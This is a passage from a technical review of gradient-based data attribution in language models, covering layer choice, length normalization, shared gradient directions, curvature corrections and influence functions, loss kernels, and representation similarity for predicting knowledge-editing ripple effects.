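The researchers had more success with a voting scheme in which each layer and validation example votes only for the training examples it ranks lowest. This raised the win rate of the dot product over all of Mistral's layers from 0.27 to 0.81 and that of the head from 0.27 to 0.75, although it made the cosine worse in most cases. The head therefore did contain useful information, and its earlier low win rate was partly due to how the researchers had combined the scores. This makes it hard to apply a ranking of layers from one method to another.

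This result is even harder to apply to facts, because finding mislabeled examples is a different task from finding related knowledge. When Vitel and Chhabra instead looked for training examples of the same category as a test example, such as the same type of math problem, the early layers of Qwen and Mistral worked poorly. Layers 20 to 24 were usually best. In Mistral, those layers are in the second half of the model, where the cosine had been poor at finding mislabeled examples. The experiments also covered only the embeddings, the head, and small trainable matrices added to the attention blocks. They did not test the MLP blocks, which ROME edits.

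### Layer comparisons on factual questions

Recent work with factual questions hasn't settled on a best layer either. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) compared every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The researchers used each of these layers' gradients to select training data, then fine-tuned the model on each selection. Layers with strong gradients that stayed stable when the wording changed tended to yield better data. These layers were in the middle of the model, though not always at the same layer number.

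*Grad Detect* (2026) used gradients to detect wrong answers to trivia questions in eleven models. Gradients from the last five layers alone kept 98 to 99 percent of the detection accuracy of all layers, and those from the first five kept 96 to 97 percent. Information about whether an answer is right seems to be spread through the whole model, so it is risky to treat one layer as the place where a fact is stored.

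The type of module may matter as much as its depth. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) switched off blocks in groups of neighboring layers and measured the effect on factual words and on function words such as "the". On the paper's own scale, the two effects differed by 9.9 for MLP blocks, 7.1 for attention blocks, and 9.8 for both together, so the effects of MLP and attention blocks don't simply add up. The experiment tested which blocks a model needs for factual words and did not measure gradient similarity, but it is a reason to be cautious about results from attention blocks alone.

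None of these three studies compares the gradients of two facts at each layer and then checks which layer best predicts the effect of an edit. Even Yu and colleagues' detailed study of fact tracing added up the scores of all layers instead of comparing them. Among other methods, CLaRE chooses a layer using a profile based on internal vectors and ROME uses causal tracing, but neither shows which layers have the most informative gradients.

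### What a careful study would report

Until there is such a comparison, a single whole-model cosine leaves out too much. A study should give the cosine for each layer along with the gradient lengths, so that readers can see which layers dominate the total. It should separate attention, MLP, embedding and output weights, and show the average cosine between unrelated facts for each. If it aims to predict an edit, it should also report the cosine for the weights that the edit changes.

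Readers also need to know whether the researchers chose the layer before they saw the results. Suppose a model has 32 layers and gradient similarity predicts nothing in any of them. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81 percent. Neighboring layers resemble each other, which lowers that chance, but the best of 32 layers will still look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of facts and testing it on another.

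Choosing the best layers after seeing the results is less of a problem when a study concludes that a method performs poorly. Akyürek and colleagues reported results for TracIn's best combination of layers, to measure the method's full potential. This favored TracIn, but it still did worse than word matching on real facts, so the choice of layers doesn't undermine their conclusion.

Another safeguard is to state in advance why particular layers will be compared. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) left out the embedding and output layers so that shared answer words could not directly raise the cosine similarity through those weights. The remaining gradients still reflected the format of the answer more than the task, so leaving out these layers is not enough to remove the effects of surface form.

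## How do normalization and shared wording change the score?

Even without the embedding and output layers, much of a gradient has little to do with the fact. Its magnitude depends on the length of the text and the probability the model gave the answer, and its direction depends partly on the wording. Dividing the gradient by its magnitude removes differences in magnitude but not the effect of the wording.

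### Long texts and surprising answers

Most methods add up the gradients of a text's tokens, so a long text tends to have a long gradient. If the token gradients pointed in unrelated directions, a text with 100 times as many tokens would have a gradient about 10 times as long. The length grows faster if the token gradients share a direction.

A gradient is also longer when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. If only two answers are possible and the model gives the correct one probability p, the error signal at the output has length √2(1 − p). The error signal is therefore 99 times as long when p is 1 percent as when p is 99 percent.

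Suppose a fact's gradient has length 1. A short sentence stating the fact has a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 with the fact's gradient, so their dot product is 1. A long page about something else has a cosine of 0.05, but its gradient has length 40, so its dot product is 2 and it ranks first by that measure.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues ran their fact-tracing search with and without dividing by length. They compared the two versions by the average rise, in percentage points, in the correct answer's probability after one training step on a retrieved text.

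| Texts ranked by | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia sentences | Gain | Mean reciprocal rank, C4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.35 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 0.65 | 0.252 | 1.95 |

The difference is larger on C4, where passages can have up to 2,048 tokens and the dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant ones.

The cosine found texts with larger gains than the dot product did, which is surprising because the effect of a single training step depends mainly on the dot product. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues conclude that dividing by the gradients' lengths removes noise. Some of this noise may come from compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which adds a random error to every dot product. The error is roughly proportional to the gradients' lengths, so among 365 million passages, some with very long gradients will reach the top of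 the ranking by chance.

The benefit also depends on the model. When Akyürek and colleagues stopped dividing by length, the mean reciprocal rank (out of 100) fell by 32.9 points with checkpoints from pretraining. With checkpoints from fine-tuning it fell by 3.4, which was within the margin of error.

### What dividing by length discards

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) gives a reason for the division beyond the fact that it works. Suppose that training on any text z may move the weights only by a fixed distance r. The loss on the fact then falls by about

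r (g_fact · g_z) / |g_z| = r |g_fact| cos(g_fact, g_z)

Since r and |g_fact| are the same for every text, this ranks the texts by their cosine with the fact. Scores like this, which compare a text's effect on one prediction with its effect on the whole model, are called relative influence. TrackStar's normalization matches a different version, which limits the overall change in loss instead of the distance.

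Ordinary influence functions tended to pick atypical or misclassified training examples that were otherwise unrelated to the prediction, while relative influence picked more specific ones. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) found the same weakness in three measures based on dot products, which selected training examples with extremely long gradients. Replacing the dot product with the cosine helped. Using the straight-line distance between gradients also helped, because a very long gradient is far from nearly all others.

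However, a text with a long gradient may have changed the model a lot, and the cosine doesn't show this. *RelatIF* therefore doesn't recommend relative influence for every purpose. Someone who suspects that a dataset contains bad examples may want to see both rankings. The cosine also doesn't show which of two facts would change more if the other were trained, as with the 1.92 and 0.48 in the two-weight model.

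Researchers can keep both kinds of information with little storage. *Select or Project?* (2026) points out that if a study stores the dot product and the two squared lengths for each matrix, anyone can later calculate the cosine for any combination of matrices without the gradients themselves.

### Directions that many examples share

Two gradients can have a high cosine because they share a component that nearly every gradient has. In the gradients (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), for example, the first entry is the shared part and the others are specific to each fact. The dot product is 9 and both lengths are √10, so the cosine is 0.9. Without the shared part, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The cosine can be high even when the fact-specific parts point in opposite directions. The gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but removing the shared first entry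 leaves 1 and −1.

The prompt template is an obvious source of such directions, since "The capital of … is" produces similar activations whatever the country. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found that their searches kept returning texts that mostly imitated the template. They reduced the weight of about 1,000 directions (out of 65,536) that were strong across their factual questions. This raised the mean reciprocal rank on Wikipedia sentences from 0.295 to 0.365.

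A shared answer token can also raise the score. *FASTTRACK* gives the example of a question about the office of comptroller, whose answer is "Maryland". The second-best match by gradient cosine was a sentence listing the states where something is found, with "Maryland" as the missing word. But shared answers don't fully explain how well gradients perform. Akyürek and colleagues tested a baseline that gives every text with the right answer the same score and every other text zero. Its mean reciprocal rank on real facts was 14.5, compared with 48.6 for TracIn.

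Answer format can affect the score as much as content does. When Akyürek and colleagues counted the marker that ends an answer as part of the answer, TracIn's score fell by 24.8 points with pretraining checkpoints but did not fall with fine-tuning checkpoints. In pretraining, the model had learned to fill several gaps in a row, so it gave a low probability to the text stopping after one. Every example therefore probably had a similarly large error at the marker.

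Long texts also share frequent words and stock phrases, whose gradients add up. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the gradients' squared length lies along their average direction. In the example with a cosine of 0.9, that share would be 95 percent. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model for three kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Median length of the response, in tokens | Share along the average direction | Average cosine with that direction |
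|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to varied instructions | 33 | 1.6% | −0.02 |
| Short mathematical solutions | 159 | 10.0% | 0.40 |
| Long mathematical reasoning | 4,826 | 43.8% | 0.71 |

So two long solutions would have a cosine of about 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 even if they had nothing else in common. Length seems to be part of the cause, because cutting the same long solutions to 256 tokens reduced the share from 46 to 3 percent.

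The improvement from reducing the weight of template directions suggests that this problem also affects factual questions. The first row might suggest otherwise, because factual answers are short, but the instructions in that row were varied, whereas studies of facts often fill in one template hundreds of times.

### The same fact in other words

Wording can also make a gradient cosine too low. Each training sentence in Akyürek and colleagues' dataset has either its subject or its object blanked out, so the model may have to predict a different word for a sentence that states the right fact than for the question. *FASTTRACK* reports that the cosine version of TracIn could not find such sentences. On 100 questions and a pool of 10,000 sentences, TracIn's F1 score was 0.02, compared with 0.40 for word matching.

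The product of input similarity and error similarity would predict this, because a different answer token changes the error signal. Akyürek and colleagues had avoided the problem by giving each sentence the score of its best-matching blank, which may be one reason TracIn did much better in their tests.

TracIn scored perfectly on the invented facts, even though their wording varied. *FASTTRACK*'s further claim that gradient similarity is meaningful only when the question and answer are identical is therefore too strong.

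In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measured the effect of wording directly by training Llama models on 48 tasks, such as question answering and summarization, with the same examples in several human-written wordings. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradients of two wordings had an average cosine of 0.543, and the least similar pair averaged 0.294. The values for the 8-billion-parameter model were almost the same. These gradients were computed over whole batches, so the cosine for two wordings of a single fact could be higher or lower.

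On 57.2 percent of the trained weights, the gradients for at least two wordings had opposite signs. This does not necessarily indicate severe conflict, because there were about five wordings per task and a weight counts if just one gradient differs in sign from the rest. Five unrelated gradients would include opposite signs on 94 percent of the weights. If the entries followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, the figure would be 67 percent. The measured value is therefore roughly what we would expect from the cosine alone, and adds little to it.

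Disagreement was greatest in the early layers. In the larger model, the share of weights with conflicting signs fell by 23 percentage points from the first block to the last. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), which appears to report the same experiments, suggests that the disagreement comes from the surface form of the prompt and fades as the model's representations become more abstract.

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh found an average cosine of 0.85 between facts and their negations in one model, well above the 0.54 for two wordings of the same task. The studies used different models, layers and tasks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, they make it hard to defend any fixed threshold for deciding that two prompts express the same knowledge.

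### Facts the model already knows well

A fact's gradient shrinks once the model knows the fact well, which is called saturation. Dividing the gradient by its length corrects for the shrinking, but the direction then depends on which wrong answers still get the remaining probability.

To see this at the output layer, let p be the probability of the correct answer and let e be a list with 1 for that answer and 0 for every other. Let q list how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers, so that its entries add up to 1. The error signal is

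δ = (1 − p)(q − e)

As p approaches 1, the first factor shrinks to nothing. The cosine cancels that factor and keeps only q − e. For two facts with the same answer, the error cosine is

(1 + q · q′) / √((1 + |q|²)(1 + |q′|²))

Suppose the correct answer for both facts is "Paris" and the model gives it 99 percent probability each time. If the remaining 1 percent goes to "Rome" in both cases, the error cosine is 1. If it goes to "Rome" for one fact and "Lyon" for the other, the cosine is 0.5. If it is spread thinly over thousands of words, the cosine is close to 1.

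The error cosine can vary twice as much when the two facts have different answers. If the answers are "Paris" and "Rome" and each is the other's only competitor, the cosine is −1. If the only competitor is instead "Lyon" for "Paris" and "Milan" for "Rome", it is 0. In all these cases, the model predicts both answers equally well.

Saturation may also explain why TrackStar did worse on very common facts in Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues' results. When a fact's subject and object appeared together in more than 10,000 passages, TrackStar's top texts were less likely to state the fact than they were for rarer facts. For example, the top text for the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. The researchers suggest that the model learned such facts early, so little gradient was left at the end of training. They also attribute the result partly to faulty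 questions, such as one asking which country "City" is in.

Studies of editing mostly use facts that the model already knows, so the gradients are usually saturated. Reporting the probability of each answer would show how serious the problem is. Comparing only pairs of facts whose answers have similar probabilities would also help, though the competing answers could still differ.

### Baselines for a gradient cosine

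A cosine of 0.6 between two facts means little until we know the typical cosine between unrelated facts. We have to measure that baseline rather than derive it from random directions. In a space of a billion weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√1,000,000,000, or 0.00003. The gradients of almost any two prompts will have a much higher cosine, because both prompts are in English and the same model processes them.

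A better baseline uses pairs that share one feature at a time. The table shows possible controls for the prompt "Paris is the capital of", with the answer "France".

| Other prompt and its answer | What it shares with the first |
|---|---|
| "The city of Paris serves as the capital of": France | the whole fact |
| "Camembert cheese comes from": France | the answer |
| "Tokyo is the capital of": Japan | the relation and the template |
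| "The country governed from Tokyo is": Japan | the relation |
| "Tolstoy is the author of": Anna Karenina | part of the template |

If the paraphrase scores 0.6 and the cheese example scores 0.55, most of the similarity probably comes from the word "France". If "Tokyo is the capital of" scores 0.8 and the reworded question about Tokyo scores 0.1, the high score comes from the shared template rather than the relation.

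One control pair's score could be unusual by chance, so a study needs hundreds of pairs of each kind to form a null distribution, the spread of scores for pairs that share no fact. Suppose the cosines of unrelated pairs with the same template are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A related pair at 0.70 would then be unremarkable, since about 16 percent of unrelated pairs would score at least as high.

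Lee and colleagues ranked 30,000 mathematical solutions by their gradient cosine with 50 example problems from the AIME, an American competition. As a control, they replaced the examples with texts of similar length and loss that were not chosen for relevance to the AIME. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the old one, so most of the ranking had little to do with the competition.

Subtracting the average gradient left this correlation at 0.87. Gradients can share strong directions that don't show up in the average. If half the gradients contain a component of length 3 and the other half contain its reverse, that component averages to zero, but pairs can still score about 0.9 or −0.9. Lee and colleagues therefore also removed the 50 directions along which the gradients varied most. This reduced the correlation to 0.28, while removing 50 random directions had no effect.

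The correction also made it easier to identify which of five problem sets had produced a ranking, raising accuracy from 56 to 71 percent. Models trained on solutions selected with the correction averaged 45.9 percent on four competitions, only slightly above the 44.9 percent without it, with one training run for each.

Anyone who applies this remedy to facts should estimate the average from a large, separate set, because subtracting the average of just two gradients from each always leaves them pointing in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Removing shared directions can also remove too much. If a model uses the same weights for every capital city, the gradients for all the capital prompts will share a direction as a result, and the correction will delete it along with the template's effect. Estimating the directions from prompts that use the same template for other relations would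 reduce this risk.

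## Why does the curvature of the loss matter?

The plain gradient cosine counts all directions in weight space equally. Removing shared directions from the gradients makes those directions count for less. Influence functions also weight directions unequally, dividing by the curvature of the loss in each one, which can turn a strong positive similarity into a negative one.

### The Hessian and its inverse

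Curvature measures how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. If the slope for a weight rises from 0 to 100 when the weight increases by 1, the curvature there is 100. The Hessian matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. The entry in row i and column j is how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases.

Suppose a model has two weights and is at a minimum of its average training loss. The curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and the weights don't interact. The loss on fact E has the gradient (10, 1), and the loss on fact F has (10, −2). Their dot product is 100 − 2 = 98, and their cosine is 98/(√101 × √104), or 0.96. A small training step on E would therefore lower the loss on F.

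Now suppose we give E a little extra weight ε in the training data and train the model to its new minimum. By the influence-function formula, the model's weights shift by −εH⁻¹g, which is −0.1ε for the first weight and −ε for the second. The second weight moves ten times as far, although E's gradient there is a tenth as large, because moving it hardly raises the loss on everything else. The loss on F rises by 10 × (−0.1ε) + (−2) × (−ε) = ε.

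The curvature-corrected product gives the same verdict:

g_EᵀH⁻¹g_F = (10 × 10)/100 + (1 × −2)/1 = −1

Dividing by the corrected lengths, √2 and √5, gives −0.32.

Both results are correct, but the 98 applies to one step of training on E alone, while the −1 applies to the end of further training on E and all the other data. That further training reverses most of the first weight's movement.

### The same model with a different cosine

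The plain cosine also depends on how the model's weights are stored. Suppose a programmer stores a tenth of the second weight and multiplies it by 10 wherever the model uses it. The model gives the same answer to every prompt, so it stores the same facts. But changing the stored number by 1 now has the same effect as changing the original weight by 10, so the second entry of each gradient grows tenfold. The gradients become (10, 10) and (10, −20), and their cosine is −100/(√200 × √500) = −0.32.

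The curvature for the stored number grows from 1 to 100 because curvature is a second derivative, so the factor of 10 from the change of scale applies twice. The corrected product is still 100/100 − 200/100 = −1. In general, any invertible linear change of the weights, θ = Mφ, turns g into Mᵀg and H into MᵀHM, and the Ms cancel in gᵀH⁻¹g.

Real networks have this freedom too. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) points out that it can make the size of a single weight or gradient meaningless in networks with ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the gradients for the incoming weights shrink tenfold and those for the outgoing weights grow tenfold.

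Switching off that neuron has the same effect in both versions of the network. A test that removes neurons to see which facts depend on them would therefore give identical results for both, even though the cosines between the facts' gradients could differ. This is a serious problem for using raw cosines to infer which facts the model has learned or where it stores them.

The raw cosine is still informative, because plain gradient descent takes a different step in the rescaled network and the gradient dot product correctly predicts the effect of that step. It describes how one set of weights would respond to one kind of training. Comparing raw cosines between models is especially risky, because the models may differ in the scales of their weights as well as in how they store facts.

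### Practical estimates of curvature

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Many methods start from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the weights. If the answers are sampled from the model's own predictions, then for the usual language-model loss this matrix equals the average outer product of each example's gradient with itself. Directions in which gradients are typically large therefore have high curvature.

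The simplest correction divides each gradient entry by the square root of that weight's second moment. The second moment is a running average of the weight's squared gradient, which optimizers such as Adam already keep. If the second moments in the example were 100 and 1, the gradients would become (1, 1) and (1, −2), with a cosine of −0.32. The correction treats each weight separately, so it misses curvature that involves several weights at once.

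The gradient autocorrelation matrix includes those interactions. Researchers calculate it by averaging the outer products of many examples' gradients, usually after compressing the gradients so the matrix fits in memory. TRAK and TrackStar both use it.

A weight matrix's gradient combines input activations and error signals, and K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) uses this structure to approximate the curvature. It averages the outer products of the activations into a matrix A and those of the error signals into a matrix G, then uses their Kronecker product, G ⊗ A, as the approximation. This treats activations and error signals as statistically independent and ignores interactions between layers. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, A and G have about 17 million entries each, compared with 281 trillion in the full curvature matrix.

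When each fact contributes a single token, the K-FAC version of the gradient dot product is

(δ₁ᵀG⁻¹δ₂)(a₁ᵀA⁻¹a₂)

This is the earlier product of error similarity and input similarity, with each factor corrected separately. Input directions that nearly every prompt shares now contribute less. ROME also applies the input correction, because its formula multiplies the edited fact's input activation by the inverse of a matrix like A. At the edited layer, the effect on another prompt is therefore proportional to a₁ᵀA⁻¹a₂ rather than to the plain dot product of the inputs.

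EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies but corrects the estimated curvature along each one. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that the structure that EK-FAC assumes still causes errors that more data cannot remove.

### Damping

Dividing by curvature that is close to zero magnifies any noise in the gradients. To reduce this effect, researchers usually add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping. For example, the 2023 paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses the Gauss-Newton Hessian with damping. In the two-weight example, the choice of λ determines the sign of the result.

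| Damping λ | Normalized product for facts E and F |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 |
| 1 | about 0 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 |

With heavy damping, λ is much larger than the differences in curvature, so the result approaches the plain cosine. Damping also makes the result depend on how the weights are scaled again, because it adds the same λ to every weight's curvature. A study that reports a curvature-corrected similarity should therefore also report λ.

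### What the corrections add in fact tracing

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested several of these corrections when they developed TrackStar. The table shows the results for their search of Wikipedia sentences. The gain is again the rise in the correct answer's probability.

| Correction, in addition to dividing by length | Mean reciprocal rank | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 0.65 |
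| Gradient autocorrelation | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Optimizer second moments | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| Both, with task-specific autocorrelation | 0.365 | 0.90 |

Either correction improved the ranking a little, but using both was no better than using one, probably because they approximate the same curvature. The task-specific version, the correction for template directions described earlier, helped more. It estimates the autocorrelation with 90 percent of the weight on the gradients of factual questions rather than on those of the candidate texts. The choice of data for measuring curvature therefore mattered more than the choice of approximation.

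Even so, dividing by length improved the ranking more than any of these corrections did. The experiment also matched facts with texts, so it doesn't show how much a curvature correction would improve predictions about which facts change together.

### Specific facts and low-curvature directions

An experiment that removed parts of a model suggests that curvature matters for stored facts in particular. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated K-FAC curvature for the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They split each matrix into components, one for each pair of input direction and error-signal direction, and ranked these by curvature. They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of three later layers, keeping only the top components that together made up 60 percent of the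 total curvature.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find an answer in a text, but it was worse at recalling one. Recall fell most for rare relations. Accuracy at naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent relative to the original model, while accuracy at naming the largest cities of countries changed by only a few points. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate, because it came from an earlier model with different training data.

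Earlier work found that the loss curves sharply around memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues explain that this is consistent with low average curvature because each example is sharp in its own direction, so the curvature in any one of these directions is low when averaged over all the data. Suppose each of 1,000 facts has a curvature of 100 in its own direction, where the other facts have none, and a curvature of 5 in a direction they all share. The average curvature is then 0.1 in each fact's own direction and 5 in the shared one.

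Plain gradient cosines may therefore underweight the directions that hold specific facts. The experiment suggests this but doesn't show it directly. When a direction has low average curvature, most examples have small gradients along it, so it contributes little to a typical dot product. High-curvature directions, which many kinds of text use, contribute more and could raise the cosine between two facts' gradients, as a shared template does.

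*Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on changing a model's behavior by altering its internal activations, similarly argues that correcting for curvature favors directions that influence a specific concept over those that disturb the model broadly.

However, Merullo and colleagues did not compare the gradients of pairs of facts, and a fact's own gradient can be large in a direction where the average is small. Low-curvature directions also aren't used only for facts, since removing them hurt arithmetic even more. Merullo and colleagues say that some of these directions may contain machinery for precise calculation instead of memorized material. A direct test would compare how well plain and corrected cosines predict the effects of the same edits.

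### Correlating losses instead of gradients

Another approach avoids calculating the Hessian. Researchers change a trained model's weights slightly, many times over, and record the losses on two examples each time. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, the two examples are sensitive to the same weight changes. Adam and colleagues define the loss kernel as the covariance of the two losses:

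K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

Here ℓ(z; w) is the loss on example z with weights w. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two losses' standard deviations gives their correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues is the negative of this covariance when one example is a training example and the other is a test example.

The changes to the weights are not completely random. Starting from the trained weights w*, the method takes small training steps with added noise and a pull back toward w*. In the long run, this should sample weights with a probability proportional to

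exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where L is the total training loss. A larger β keeps the training loss lower, and a larger γ keeps the weights closer to w*. The samples spread out more in directions with low curvature, because moving in those directions does little harm to the training loss.

The connection with gradient similarity follows if both losses are nearly linear over the sampled region. Each loss then changes by its gradient times the change in the weights, so

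K(z, z′) ≈ g₁ᵀΣg₂

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weight changes. If the changes are equally large in every direction and independent of each other, K is proportional to the gradient dot product and the correlation equals the gradient cosine. If the training loss is roughly quadratic around a minimum at w*, Σ is about (βH + γI)⁻¹. With β = 1, this is the damped influence formula without its minus sign, and γ has the role of λ. The damping table therefore applies here too, and a different γ could reverse the sign of the correlation between two facts.

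When the losses are not linear, the covariance contains information that the gradients lack. For normally distributed weight changes, the next term in the approximation is ½ tr(H₁ΣH₂Σ), where H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians of the two examples' losses and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This term matters when a model predicts two facts almost perfectly. Their gradients are close to zero, but changing a weight that both facts depend on still raises both losses.

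If both losses are at a minimum, this term can't be negative. A positive covariance would then show that the facts depend on some of the same directions, whether or not training on one would help the other. That makes the covariance a closer measure of shared storage, in the "shared weights" sense, than a gradient cosine.

Adam and colleagues also prove that the covariance is zero if two tasks depend on entirely separate weights and the training data divides between them in the same way. An experiment with two kinds of arithmetic, described later, agrees with this. But a covariance of zero doesn't show that two tasks use separate weights, because opposing effects can cancel, as they can in a gradient dot product. The researchers add that real networks may not keep their mechanisms in separate weights, at least not without a change of coordinates.

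### How well the loss correlations work

In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between the losses on words and their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and between the losses on "3" and "three". Qin and colleagues had found GradSim values near zero for most translated facts. These results don't show that loss correlations detect shared facts better than GradSim does, because Kreer and colleagues compared single words, while Qin and colleagues compared whole facts in a different model. The Pythia experiment also varied only the attention weights.

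Kreer and colleagues compared the methods more directly by retraining a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and checking how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The Bayesian influence function and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both consistently beat TRAK and the plain gradient dot product. But in a fine-tuning test with a 14-million-parameter language model, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the weights of language models.

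The method also takes a lot of computation. Adam and colleagues needed three hours on four high-end graphics processors to compare 10,000 images in one network. They recommend the loss kernel for finding candidates to investigate, because a correlation between two losses doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

### Do influence functions work in deep networks?

These corrections would be of limited use if influence functions failed in deep networks, as some researchers have argued they do. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of removing training examples and retraining. The first test used a network small enough to calculate the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but only 0.51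 without it.

The estimates also got worse as networks grew. Widening a small network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, while the highest curvature increased. Basu and colleagues suggest that high curvature is part of the explanation, because it shrinks the range over which a linear approximation is accurate. For a large image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15.

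But retraining is an unreliable standard at that scale. When the researchers continued training the large classifier on all the photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examined how researchers validate influence functions.

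Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a broader reply. They divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three of these come from asking a different question:

- Influence functions start from the trained weights, whereas full retraining starts again from the initial ones.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
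- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

The other two parts are true errors, one from the linear approximation and one from estimating the inverse Hessian. The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every type of neural network tested, including a small transformer.

They then defined the quantity that influence functions do estimate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It measures how the weights would change if we altered the importance of one example while penalizing changes to the model's other predictions and to the weights themselves. The table shows how well influence estimates for networks trained on handwritten digits correlated with three possible standards.

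| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

For questions about stored facts, the PBRF may be a more useful standard than retraining, because someone who edits one fact wants to know what happens when the model changes that fact and keeps its other predictions the same. The PBRF also remains influential. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions.

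Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of their tasks with language models. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior.

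Vitel and Chhabra reply that these experiments averaged the scores over all layers, and that choosing layers or combining their scores differently can give better results. Their own evidence comes mainly from finding mislabeled examples, whereas Li and colleagues' tests included searches for harmful data and hidden triggers.

Choosing better layers also doesn't solve the third problem, because whether an answer changes depends on its margin over the closest wrong answer, not on the loss alone.

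## Is similarity of internal representations a better guide?

In a direct test on knowledge editing, comparing the internal vectors that two prompts produce predicted ripple effects better than GradSim did. This comparison also needs only forward passes through the model, whereas calculating gradients requires a backward pass for every fact.

### What the activations leave out

Representation similarity is the cosine similarity between two prompts' activation vectors at a layer and token the researcher chooses. CLaRE, proposed by Baser and colleagues, uses the last token of the subject and the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts, usually about a third of the way through the model.

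Representation similarity is roughly the input factor of the gradient cosine without the error factor, so it doesn't depend on the answers. In the Paris and Rome example, the questions about the capitals of France and Italy had an input cosine of 0.9, but training on one harmed the other. One could guess from the activations alone that training on one fact affects the other, but not whether it helps or harms.

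The vector at the last subject token can also leave out the relation. In GPT-style models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of" have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 at "Paris". Many of Baser and colleagues' prompts put the relation first, as in "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is", so the vector at "Hepburn" can include it. Changing the word order of the prompts could therefore change the score for the same two facts.

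### CLaRE against GradSim

Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each of three models, they selected 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one as a control, and made the edits with five methods, including ROME and MEMIT. They measured the ripple effect on the control fact in two ways: as the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer, and as the length of the vector of changes in all token scores. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five methods. A rank correlation of 1 means a measure ranks the pairs in the same order as their ripple effects.

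| Model | Ripple effect measured by | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Answer's log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT2-XL | All token scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Answer's log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | All token scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
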